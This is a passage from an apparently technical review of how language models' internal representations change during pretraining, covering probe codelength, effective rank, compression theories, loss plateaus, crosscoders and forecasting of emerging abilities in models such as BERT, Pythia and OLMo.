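A rotation doesn't affect how well the best linear probe can predict the labels. It also wouldn't affect the number of bits needed to describe the probe if the prior treated all directions alike. The prior in the BERT study doesn't quite treat them alike, because it favours probes that ignore whole coordinates. If a distinction lay along a single coordinate, the probe could ignore the other 767, but after a rotation it might need all 768. When a distinction is spread over many coordinates, most rotations will leave it spread out, and the shortest achievable codelength will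 barely change.

The codelength could still fall because distinctions gradually line up with single coordinates. A researcher could test this by applying a random rotation to each checkpoint's vectors before fitting the probe. If the codelength still fell across checkpoints, alignment with the coordinates would not be the reason.

A rotation of the whole running vector wouldn't explain the shifts between layers, because it affects every layer alike and gives no advantage to a newly trained probe that uses one layer more than another. Random drift could change the layer weights, but it would probably do so differently in each run, and in BERT the shifts were much the same for all five seeds. Changes in vector length could still explain the shifts, because if the vectors in one layer became longer, the probe could give that layer less weight and still use it as much. BERT limits this effect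 by rescaling the vectors after every layer, but the learned scaling factors can still change their length.

A change in CKA between checkpoints would also rule out a pure rotation. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose subspace angles to compare tasks with different texts, because measures such as CKA require the same inputs on both sides. For a single task, researchers could run the same texts through each checkpoint and compute CKA from the same saved models.

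Tests with few labels come closest to showing that a change in representations matters. A new probe trained on 50 examples would be as accurate after a pure rotation as before it, provided that its training method favours no particular coordinates. If a probe needs fewer examples to reach the same accuracy at a later checkpoint, the representations have become easier to learn from, even if probes trained with plenty of labels score the same at both checkpoints.

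## Does more compression mean more knowledge?

Only some kinds of compression are evidence that a model has learned something. The word can mean that a task's labels take fewer bits to encode given the model's representations, that the representations occupy fewer dimensions, or that the model predicts text better and could therefore encode it in fewer bits. A shorter encoding of the labels suggests that the labelled property has become easier to learn from the representations, and better prediction is the goal of pretraining. But a drop in the number of dimensions can accompany a gain, a loss or no change in what a model can do.

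### Three meanings of compression

Suppose a model represents each token with only two numbers. At checkpoint A, the first number records whether the text is about cooking or sport, and the second is always zero. At checkpoint B, the second number records whether the token is a noun or a verb. At checkpoint C, the model no longer records the topic. A researcher probes each checkpoint with 1,000 tokens, half of them nouns and half verbs.

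| Checkpoint | What the vectors record | Dimensions in use | Bits for the noun and verb labels | Prediction of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Topic | 1 | 1,000 | Worse than B |
| B | Topic and part of speech | 2 | About 30 | Best |
| C | Part of speech | 1 | About 30 | Worse than B |

From A to B, the label code gets shorter and prediction improves, but the vectors occupy more dimensions. From B to C, the vectors occupy fewer dimensions, prediction gets worse and the label code stays the same. By dimension count alone, A and C are more compressed than B, although B contains the most information.

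In real models, the different kinds of compression are only loosely related. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, fed a range of texts to three fully trained models from the OPT family. For each text, they measured how well the model predicted it and the intrinsic dimension of the model's representations. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. A coiled spring takes up three dimensions of space but has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number gives the position of any point along the wire.

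Texts that the models predicted better tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. But the link held for only some of the 12 methods of estimating the dimension. The correlations also compare different texts in the same model, not different checkpoints, so they don't show that intrinsic dimension falls as a model learns to predict better.

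Intrinsic dimension is hard to estimate. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) spaced up to 200 points evenly along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. The helix has an intrinsic dimension of one, but two widely used estimators did not give this answer, and the estimates from one of them grew without limit as the number of points increased.

Linear dimension can also behave differently from intrinsic dimension. According to *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), linear dimension in Pythia models grows in proportion to the number of entries in the model's vectors, while intrinsic dimension is far lower and hardly depends on model size. Intrinsic dimension also changes sharply around step 1,000, when the models' grammatical and semantic abilities emerge.

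### Why a shorter label code suggests learning

The best reason to treat a shorter label code as learning is that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the property. In Voita and Titov's online code, labels take more bits until the probe has learned it. Suppose each of 1,000 labels takes 1 bit before that point and 0.1 bits after it. If the probe needs 500 examples at an early checkpoint and only 50 at a later one, the code shrinks from 550 bits to 145.

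Both probes end up equally accurate, but the later one needs a tenth of the examples because a simple rule already separates the classes in the model's vectors. The variational code supports the same argument, except that the later probe is simpler instead of needing fewer examples.

Fewer dimensions also help a probe learn from few examples, but only under certain conditions. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical model of pretraining. The model first finds the directions along which unlabelled data vary most, keeps some of them and discards the rest. It then fits a linear predictor to a separate set of labelled examples.

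When there was plenty of unlabelled data but few labels, keeping as few directions as possible gave the best predictions, because a predictor with fewer inputs is less able to fit noise. Keeping more directions was better when there was little unlabelled data. The best number also depended on how well the task aligned with the directions of greatest variation, since the predictor can't use a discarded direction. Njaradi and colleagues report similar patterns in probes on pretrained language models.

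A probe is separate from the model, so it may use directions that BERT's upper layers ignore. Evidence from fine-tuning partly answers this objection, because there the model itself uses the representations. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) limits fine-tuning to a small set of adjustable numbers, which a fixed random mapping spreads across all the model's weights. A task's intrinsic dimension is the size of the smallest set that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. (This is a property of the weights, unlike the intrinsic dimension of representations.) The researchers pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of several tasks at successive checkpoints. It kept falling during pretraining, even though the model had not been trained on those tasks.

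Later checkpoints therefore needed a simpler change before their own layers could use their representations for the tasks. Because they still needed a change, the result shows that pretraining had prepared the model to learn the tasks, but not that the model already used the relevant properties when predicting words. A shorter label code supports a similar conclusion about a single property.

### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

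*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how measures of dimension change during pretraining. The researchers ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and kept the last layer's vector for each passage's last token.

They then found the perpendicular directions along which these vectors vary most. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the vectors' covariance matrix. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i, then

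effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions each have 25% of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18, although the vectors still vary in four directions.

Eigenvalue decay is how quickly the variance falls from the leading direction to the rest. Li and colleagues fit a power law in which the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to i^−α. If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the leading direction's variance, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. A higher α means the variance is more concentrated, so the effective rank is usually lower.

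### Three phases in OLMo and Pythia

Li and colleagues found that the loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but the effective rank fell, rose and then fell again. This happened in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Phase | Effective rank | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, while the learning rate rises | Falls quickly | Produced repetitive text unrelated to the context |
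| Expansion ("entropy-seeking") | Rises two- to threefold | Came to match the frequencies of short word sequences |
| Contraction ("compression-seeking") | Falls | Improved most on TriviaQA |

The phases also appeared in the middle layers, and they did not depend on which texts the researchers used. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have gone through further expansion and contraction later in training.

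To measure memorisation, the researchers compared Pythia's output probabilities with those of a lookup table. For each token, the table finds the longest preceding sequence that also occurs in the training text and counts which tokens followed it there. On answers to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 72% of the matching sequences were four tokens or shorter, so the table mostly captures short phrases. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and levelled off or fell slightly afterwards.

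Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice test of school science, improved during both expansion and contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time memorisation levelled off, so most of the gain came during the contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to use longer contexts. But TriviaQA also tests whether a model has learned particular facts, and the models must produce answers rather than choose from a list. A gradual rise in the probability of the right answer could therefore appear as a sudden rise in accuracy.

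For each model with at least a billion parameters, checkpoints with lower effective rank tended to have higher SciQ accuracy, with correlations from −0.62 to −0.89. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because accuracy rose during both phases, while effective rank rose in one and fell in the other. The sign of the correlation therefore depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each phase. The researchers call their findings "primarily correlational".

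They also built a small linear model to find what produces the phases. It separated common classes first, expanded, and then squeezed the rare classes into directions already in use. The contraction disappeared if all classes were equally common or if the vectors had about as many dimensions as there were classes. Effective rank therefore fell while the small model was learning something new, but the fall was a side effect of having too few dimensions and uneven class frequencies, and it did not make the learning possible.

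After pretraining, a lower effective rank sometimes came with a narrower range of answers. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers steadily lowered the effective rank of an eight-billion-parameter model. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than it had before this training, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer.

### Where is the task information?

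If contraction packed knowledge into a few leading directions, removing those directions should hurt the model badly. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance, or by keeping only those. The table shows accuracy for four of their six models on SciQ, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
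|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

In all six models, removing the leading (highest-variance) directions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, while keeping only the leading 50 left accuracy barely above chance. Most of the information for this task therefore lies outside the high-variance directions. The removal test is more informative because it shows that the models could do without the leading directions. Keeping only 50 directions discards most of the space, and 50 low-variance directions might have done just as badly.

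Li and colleagues recommend measures of the whole range of directions, such as effective rank. But effective rank weights each direction by its share of the variance, so the leading directions can dominate it. Suppose 10 directions share 90% of the variance equally and another 990 share the remaining 10%. The effective rank is 22. If the vectors' spread along the leading 10 shrinks by a third, the effective rank nearly doubles to 41, although nothing has changed in the other 990. An expansion as large as the one in OLMo and Pythia could therefore come mostly from directions that matter little for SciQ.

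### Models in which effective rank only fell

In *NITP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their own models to predict the next token and found no expansion. The effective rank of the last layer fell quickly and stayed low, while the vectors of different tokens pointed in increasingly similar directions. The researchers regard this as degeneration, because next-token prediction places few limits on most directions in the final vector.

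Both teams found an early fall, so they disagree only about what follows it. They used the same formula and layer, but their studies differed in many other ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens measured | The last one in each text | All tokens in a training batch |
| Text | Web pages | English, Chinese, code and mathematics |
| Models | OLMo-2 and Pythia | Their own, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
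| After the early fall | Rise, then another fall | Stays low |

The choice of tokens could explain the difference, because measuring all tokens includes punctuation and the first words of a text, where the model has little context to represent. The training data or the models could also explain it. Computing effective rank both ways on Pythia's public checkpoints would help separate these explanations. If effective rank fell steadily across all tokens but went through three phases on last tokens, the choice of tokens would explain the difference.

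Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent the fall by adding a second training objective, which trains the final vector to predict an early layer's representation of the next token. This kept the effective rank higher. In their nine-billion-parameter model, the extra objective raised average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 40.3% to 42.9%, while the loss on new text barely changed (1.841 without it and 1.840 with it). In a three-billion-parameter model, it also made the last layer's vectors more useful for comparing and classifying sentences, again at the same loss. Two models can therefore compress text equally well while one uses more dimensions and performs better.

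More dimensions may not be better in themselves. A model trained with a simple penalty that pushed the vectors of different tokens apart averaged 20.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 21.1% for ordinary training and 23.6% for the new objective. The new objective's gain seems to have come from predicting something useful about the next token, and the higher effective rank may have been a by-product.

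### Compression in the middle layers

Dimensions also change from layer to layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. Vectors from a middle layer scored higher than those from the last layer on nearly every task, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model.

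Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the tokens of a single text spread out within each layer, using an entropy closely related to effective rank. In Pythia-410M, this entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepened during training. The earliest layers changed little after the first part of training. The researchers suggest that the middle layers work well because they discard noise and keep useful information. BERT had no such dip, perhaps because it uses the words on both sides of a token and has less need to discard anything.

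Two of the same researchers and their colleagues later found a simpler cause for the dip (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*). The vector for the first token of the text becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the middle layers. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the first token's vector has a length of 1,000 while the other 99 have a length of 1. Because variance depends on squared length, at least 99.99% of the total variance lies along one direction. The entropy is then close to zero, whatever directions the other 99 vectors point in.

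When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the first token's vector from growing in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In two Pythia models, the first token's long vector and the dip in entropy appeared together at around step 1,000. The dip is therefore poor evidence that the middle layers have discarded information about the rest of the text, although those layers do give better vectors for many tasks.

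The pattern across layers also varies between model families. Li and Subramani counted how many directions it takes to cover a given share of the variance. BERT, Gemma and Llama followed similar patterns, while GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia showed the opposite trend in their middle layers.

### The information bottleneck

The idea that good networks compress their inputs is older than these measurements. According to the information-bottleneck theory, an ideal representation keeps only the information in the input that helps to predict the output. A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs, for example, can forget the colour of the carpet. If X is the input, Z the representation and Y the output, the ideal representation minimises

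I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much predictive information is worth compared with forgetting.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks first gain information about the output and then discard information about the input. They believed the second phase explains why networks do well on new data. As Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning is Forgetting*, Saxe and others replied that the second phase can depend on the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input. Goldfeld and others argued that networks can do well on new data without compression.

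The activation function matters because researchers usually estimate mutual information by sorting neurons' outputs into bins. One common function, tanh, turns inputs of 3 and 4 into 0.995 and 0.999, which are likely to fall into the same bin. The difference then appears to be lost, although the exact outputs still contain it. A function that leaves positive numbers unchanged keeps 3 and 4 apart. Without a limit on precision, there may be no compression to measure. In a similar dispute about probing, Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that distinct vectors preserve all the information in a sentence.

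Language models may also forget less. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its result tends to preserve information, and that even late layers contain much that an ideal bottleneck would have removed.

### Neural collapse

Another theory, neural collapse, describes classifiers that keep training after they stop making mistakes on their training data. The vectors within each class draw together until they almost coincide, while the classes spread out at equal angles. A probe for those classes would need very little data, so the label code would be short. But if the classes were "cat" and "dog", the network would have lost the differences between breeds.

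Neural collapse doesn't necessarily reduce effective rank. When ten classes collapse completely, their means sit at equal angles and spread equally across nine dimensions. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 11 image classifiers on ten classes and measured a quantity similar to effective rank in the last layer. It ranged from 1.9 in the least accurate network to 4.2 in the most accurate, so complete collapse would have raised it.

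In 52 larger image classifiers, Yadav found that accuracy was higher when the last layer used more dimensions, but also when the number of dimensions fell more between the first layer and the last. Mordacq and colleagues studied 33 image models trained without labels and found that probes were more accurate on those with a lower intrinsic dimension. Even for finished models, then, whether compression appears to help depends on the measure used.

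Language models are also far from the conditions for neural collapse. The same words can have many continuations, so no model can predict every token correctly. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, and 50,000 vectors would need 49,999 dimensions to be at equal angles in this way. The vectors of Pythia-410M have 1,024.

### Language-model training as lossy compression

Conklin and colleagues revived the bottleneck theory for large language models. They describe pretraining as lossy compression, much as an MP3 file leaves out sounds people can't hear. They scale every vector to length 1 and record how close it is to each of 100 random directions. They then calculate how much information these scores contain about the preceding and following text. By their measure, a model is better compressed if it has more information about the following text per bit of information about the preceding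 text.

OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters went through both phases the theory predicts, and the shift to compression came as the loss began to level off. The one-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then drifted from the ideal. The pattern with size was reversed in Pythia, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had seen too little text.

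Li and colleagues, by contrast, found a contraction in Pythia-6.9B. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one team measured variance in the last layer and the other measured information averaged over all layers. Whether a model is found to compress during training therefore depends on the measure and the layers as well as the model.

Compression also sometimes removed useful information. When Conklin and colleagues took account of three or four tokens of context, the estimated information about the following text fell along with the information about the preceding text. They suggest this happens because both come from the same kind of text, so it is hard to lose information about one without losing information about the other.

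Across 47 finished models, those closer to ideal compression tended to have higher average scores on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. For one benchmark, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the correlation was only 0.07. Because these correlations compare different models, they don't show that a single model learns more as it compresses. A third factor, such as better training data, could have improved both compression and scores.

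### When compression counts as evidence

A researcher can learn more from a fall in effective rank by connecting it to a task, for example by repeating the removal test at several checkpoints. If removing the leading 50 directions reduced SciQ accuracy more and more as effective rank fell, task information would be moving into those directions. If removing them barely reduced accuracy at any checkpoint, the fall in effective rank would have little to do with the model's knowledge of science.

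Codelength is calculated from a task's labels, so BERT's late fall in part-of-speech codelength is better evidence of learning than a late fall in its effective rank would be. It suggests that parts of speech became easier to learn from BERT's representations after F1 had levelled off, but not that BERT used part-of-speech information more.

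## Does learning appear inside a model before it appears in the answers?

Learning sometimes appears inside a model before it appears in the answers. When researchers train small models on arithmetic or invented biographies, parts of the solution form while the score is still flat, and supplying the missing parts ends the plateau early. In larger language models, the gap is shorter and has more possible explanations. Almost all of this evidence comes from abilities the models are known to have acquired later, so it is little help in understanding internal changes that occur after a score reaches its ceiling, as in BERT.

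### Grokking and progress measures

The idea comes from studies of small networks whose scores jump. In grokking, a network trains repeatedly on the same examples and soon gets them all right, but its accuracy on new examples stays low until it suddenly rises much later. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, describe two early attempts to predict a jump. Nanda and others (2023) studied grokking in modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, and found a quantity computed from the weights that improved before the jump. Barak and others (2022) found one for a task called sparse parity. Researchers call such quantities progress measures.

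Sparse parity shows why a score can stay flat while a network makes progress. The network receives a row of random bits and must output whether the number of 1s at a few fixed positions is odd or even. Suppose three positions matter and the network has found two of them. The third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network still does no better than chance. A finer behavioural measure wouldn't detect this progress, because the best probability the network can assign to the right answer is 0.5 whether it has found two positions or none.

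### Quiet features

Naidu and colleagues looked for the intermediate results of a calculation rather than changes in the weights. They trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers and searching a graph. On six of them, the loss barely fell over a long range of added computation and then fell quickly. Unlike in grokking, the models did not start by memorising the training data, because they saw each example at most once.

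Binary addition resembles sparse parity. Each digit of the sum depends on two input digits and a carry, so a model that computes only the carry still predicts the digit no better than chance. Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict such intermediate results and compared them with probes on the same model with random weights. In addition and multiplication, the probes could predict carries for the early digits before the loss dropped. The researchers call these quiet features.

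To test whether a model uses a feature, they removed it. They changed each representation by the smallest amount that made the probe give both labels a probability of 0.5, and then measured the model's loss. The table shows seven of their ten tests.

| Task | Removed feature | Normal loss | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | <0.0001 | 0.031 | <0.0001 |
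| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | <0.0001 | 0.789 | <0.0001 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum of neighbouring numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
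| Breadth-first graph search | Points waiting for a visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Removing the intermediate result harmed performance in eight of the ten tests and made no difference in the other two. A probe can therefore find a correct intermediate result that the model doesn't need, perhaps because it has another copy.

The normal losses also show that the addition models had already solved the task when the researchers removed the features. The test therefore shows that a finished model uses the carry, but not that the carry information present during the plateau developed into the finished solution. This distinction matters because many quiet features became harder to detect again after the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to other representations, but they did not investigate this.

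### Ending a plateau early

Two other studies intervened during training, which tests more directly whether the hidden progress matters. Both concern attention, the part of a transformer layer that lets one token draw on earlier tokens. Each layer usually has several attention heads, and each head computes its own attention pattern, the set of weights given to the earlier tokens.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. For an input starting 3, 5, 14, the correct output starts 3, 8, 2. The model soon learned to copy the first number but got the sums wrong. Within about 50 steps, it was also producing long repetitions, and roughly 80% of its output tokens were the same as the token that followed. Its representations of different tokens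 had also become nearly parallel.

Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell. Gopalani and Hu measured attention progress, the share of attention that goes to the numbers needed for each sum. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over training, and a good part of the rise came before the loss dropped. Repetition in the model's outputs also began to decline during the plateau, so the outputs were changing in a way that accuracy didn't capture.

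The researchers then multiplied the attention on the right numbers by ten, which shortened the plateau. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. They also gave a new model the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one and trained the rest from scratch, which removed the plateau almost entirely. Giving it other trained parts instead did not help. The plateau therefore lasted about as long as the model took to learn to attend to the right numbers.

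Gopalani and Hu found a similar early collapse in real language models. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the average cosine between the representations of different tokens rose from 0.4–0.65 to more than 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. But these measurements don't link the recovery to any particular ability.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a plateau before factual recall. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained a transformer on biographies of these people. They tested it on new wordings of the same facts, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

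At first the model learned only how common each attribute value was. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, a model with no knowledge of individuals could not get its loss below about 6.6 bits per birthplace. The loss stayed at this level for a while before the model began to learn who was born where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues studied the plateau by training new models from scratch with attention patterns taken from checkpoints of an earlier run. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. During the plateau, the original model paid more and more attention to people's names when it predicted their attributes.

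However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those from an untrained model. At that stage the original model attended mainly to words that show the type of fact, such as "is a native of", and too little to the name. This helped with the general statistics but made individual facts harder to learn. The change would have looked like progress on a measure that only recorded how far attention had moved.

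As soon as the plateau ended and the model could recall facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people outside that data.

In Pythia too, attention can be the last missing part. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the 50 PolyPythias runs. On a task that required the model to continue a repeated sequence, the right answer became the top choice at different training steps in different runs. Some of the smaller models never reached that point, but all ten runs at each of the 160-million and 410-million parameter sizes did.

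For each task, the researchers took the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Changing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the rise in the right answer's probability. The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed apart from the attention patterns. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely. On a copying task, an attention pattern focused on the right token also supplies much of the answer.

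### One set of features for several checkpoints

Natural text has no known solution to compare a model with, so researchers need another way to find what has formed. Training separate probes requires a list of labels, and the directions the probes use can turn between checkpoints without any new learning. A crosscoder avoids both problems by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

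1. Run the same text through each checkpoint c and save the representation x_c of every token at one layer.
2. Multiply each x_c by a matrix E_c that belongs to that checkpoint, add the results and a constant vector b, and replace negative numbers with zero. This gives a shared list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b).
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's representation from the shared list with a second matrix and constant of its own, x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.
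4. Adjust all the matrices and constants to make the rebuilt vectors accurate while using few features per token.
5. Compare the length of a feature's column in D_c across checkpoints. If the lengths are 0, 0.2 and 1, the feature was absent at first and then grew.

A feature's column can change direction between checkpoints while the feature keeps its place in the list, so a crosscoder can follow the feature as it rotates and still distinguish it from a new one.

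In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and then persisted. Feature directions turned sharply at about that step, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and turned more slowly afterwards. The later turning was therefore mostly in features the models already had.

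Before step 1,000, the models' outputs improved before their internal features developed, at least the features that a crosscoder can find. The plateau studies found the opposite order. The loss fell quickly while few new features formed, because the models were learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

Ge and colleagues tested how features affect behaviour using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, then removed the top features or kept only those. A few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance across the checkpoints. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and the feature that contributed most changed during training.

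Bayazit and colleagues used a similar estimate on models with about one billion parameters. They compared the difference between the log-probabilities of the wrong and right verbs with and without each feature. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, and both become 0.4 when the researcher removes a feature. The feature's effect is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Dividing the feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all the checkpoints gives that checkpoint's share.

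In Pythia-1B, accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed stable up to 286 billion. At 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, the shares were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 for a feature that detects the word fragment "-ans", and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 for a feature that detects prepositions. BLOOM, a multilingual model, had similar accuracy at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but its most important features overlapped more between languages at 341 billion.

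These results are better evidence of functional change than a subspace angle, because they estimate the features' effects on the model's output. They suggest that the models came to produce the same answers in a different way, but they don't show that the new way was better, since accuracy hardly changed. The shares also leave out the size of the effects, and the researchers note that their gradient-based estimates do not strictly guarantee causation.

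### The readout has to develop too

A representation can contain the right information before the readout turns it into the right answer. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separate these two steps. The readout has a vector w for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is its inner product with the final representation h. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

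Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

so it can change even if h stays the same. Suppose h is (1, 2) and subtracting the readout vector for "is" from the one for "are" gives (1, −1). The model prefers "is", because the inner product is −1. If training changes that difference to (1, 1), the inner product becomes 3 and the same representation produces "are".

In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a linear probe classified sentence subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes given only the prompt's tokens stayed near chance, so simple word cues don't explain the result. He and colleagues then tried the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints on the same representations, and even the best was at chance, so a slow readout alone can't explain the gap. The information lay along a direction that none of those readouts used to choose the verb.

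The evidence for a slow readout is stronger for ordinary prediction. When the researchers combined Pythia-1B's representations from step 256 with its readout from step 1,000, the loss fell by 1.50 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With representations from step 512, it fell by 0.15 nats. Later readouts still did better than earlier ones after the researchers rotated the later ones to match.

That correction matters for verb agreement. Applying the final readout to Pythia-1B's representations from step 1,000 raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%, but after rotation, accuracy fell to 56.6%. Whether swapping readouts works can therefore depend on how the two checkpoints' spaces happen to line up.

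He and colleagues also trained four models with 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier and the gap between the probe and the model's own predictions closed sooner. The gap closed by step 1,024 in the standard run and by step 2,048 in the slowest, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. They ran each setting only once, and the readout held about 42% of these small models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

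Pythia's readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, about when the PolyPythias probes were ahead of the grammar tests, so the readout could explain part of that lead. It is less likely to explain gaps late in training, because after this early period each checkpoint's representations worked best with its own readout or a neighbouring one.

### Stages in the loss landscape

Another way to look for hidden development is to measure how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, track this with the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings near a local minimum whose loss is at most ε above that minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor.

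For example, if a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², w₂ can take any value, so the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 0.5. A lower coefficient means more of the weights can change without affecting the loss. In a real network, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rises.

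This measure can be used without knowing the solution, unlike the earlier progress measures. Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They divided its training into stages at the points where the curve of λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in each stage.

| Steps | Changes found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
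| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Ada Brook" occurred earlier in a text, the head responds to a second "Ada" by raising the probability of "Brook". It relies on another head that attends to the previous token. In the stage from step 900 to 6,500, the heads that would later continue repeated sequences began to pass information to one another before the researchers could measure any change in the attention patterns or outputs that depend on these heads.

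A second model learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, many of its weights fell to zero and λ dropped. Its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. The researchers found no significant change in the last stage of either this model or the language model.

Eight of the ten stages therefore had some counterpart in structure or behaviour. This is encouraging for a measure that uses no labels, but the researchers chose the other measurements while looking for counterparts, and not every counterpart was an improvement. They also say they have not established a causal connection.

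### Could anyone have predicted the gain?

In most of these studies, the researchers already knew that the ability would appear when they looked for earlier signs of it. To judge how well a sign predicts the ability, we also need runs in which the sign appears but the ability doesn't. Howe (2026) created such runs in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*.

Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty could learn to continue repeated sequences, and Howe made this impossible for the other 15 by either removing all repetition from the training text or using one layer instead of two. The ability appeared in all 30 between steps 5,650 and 7,400. As a warning sign that it would appear, Howe used the point when a head in the first layer started to attend to the previous token.

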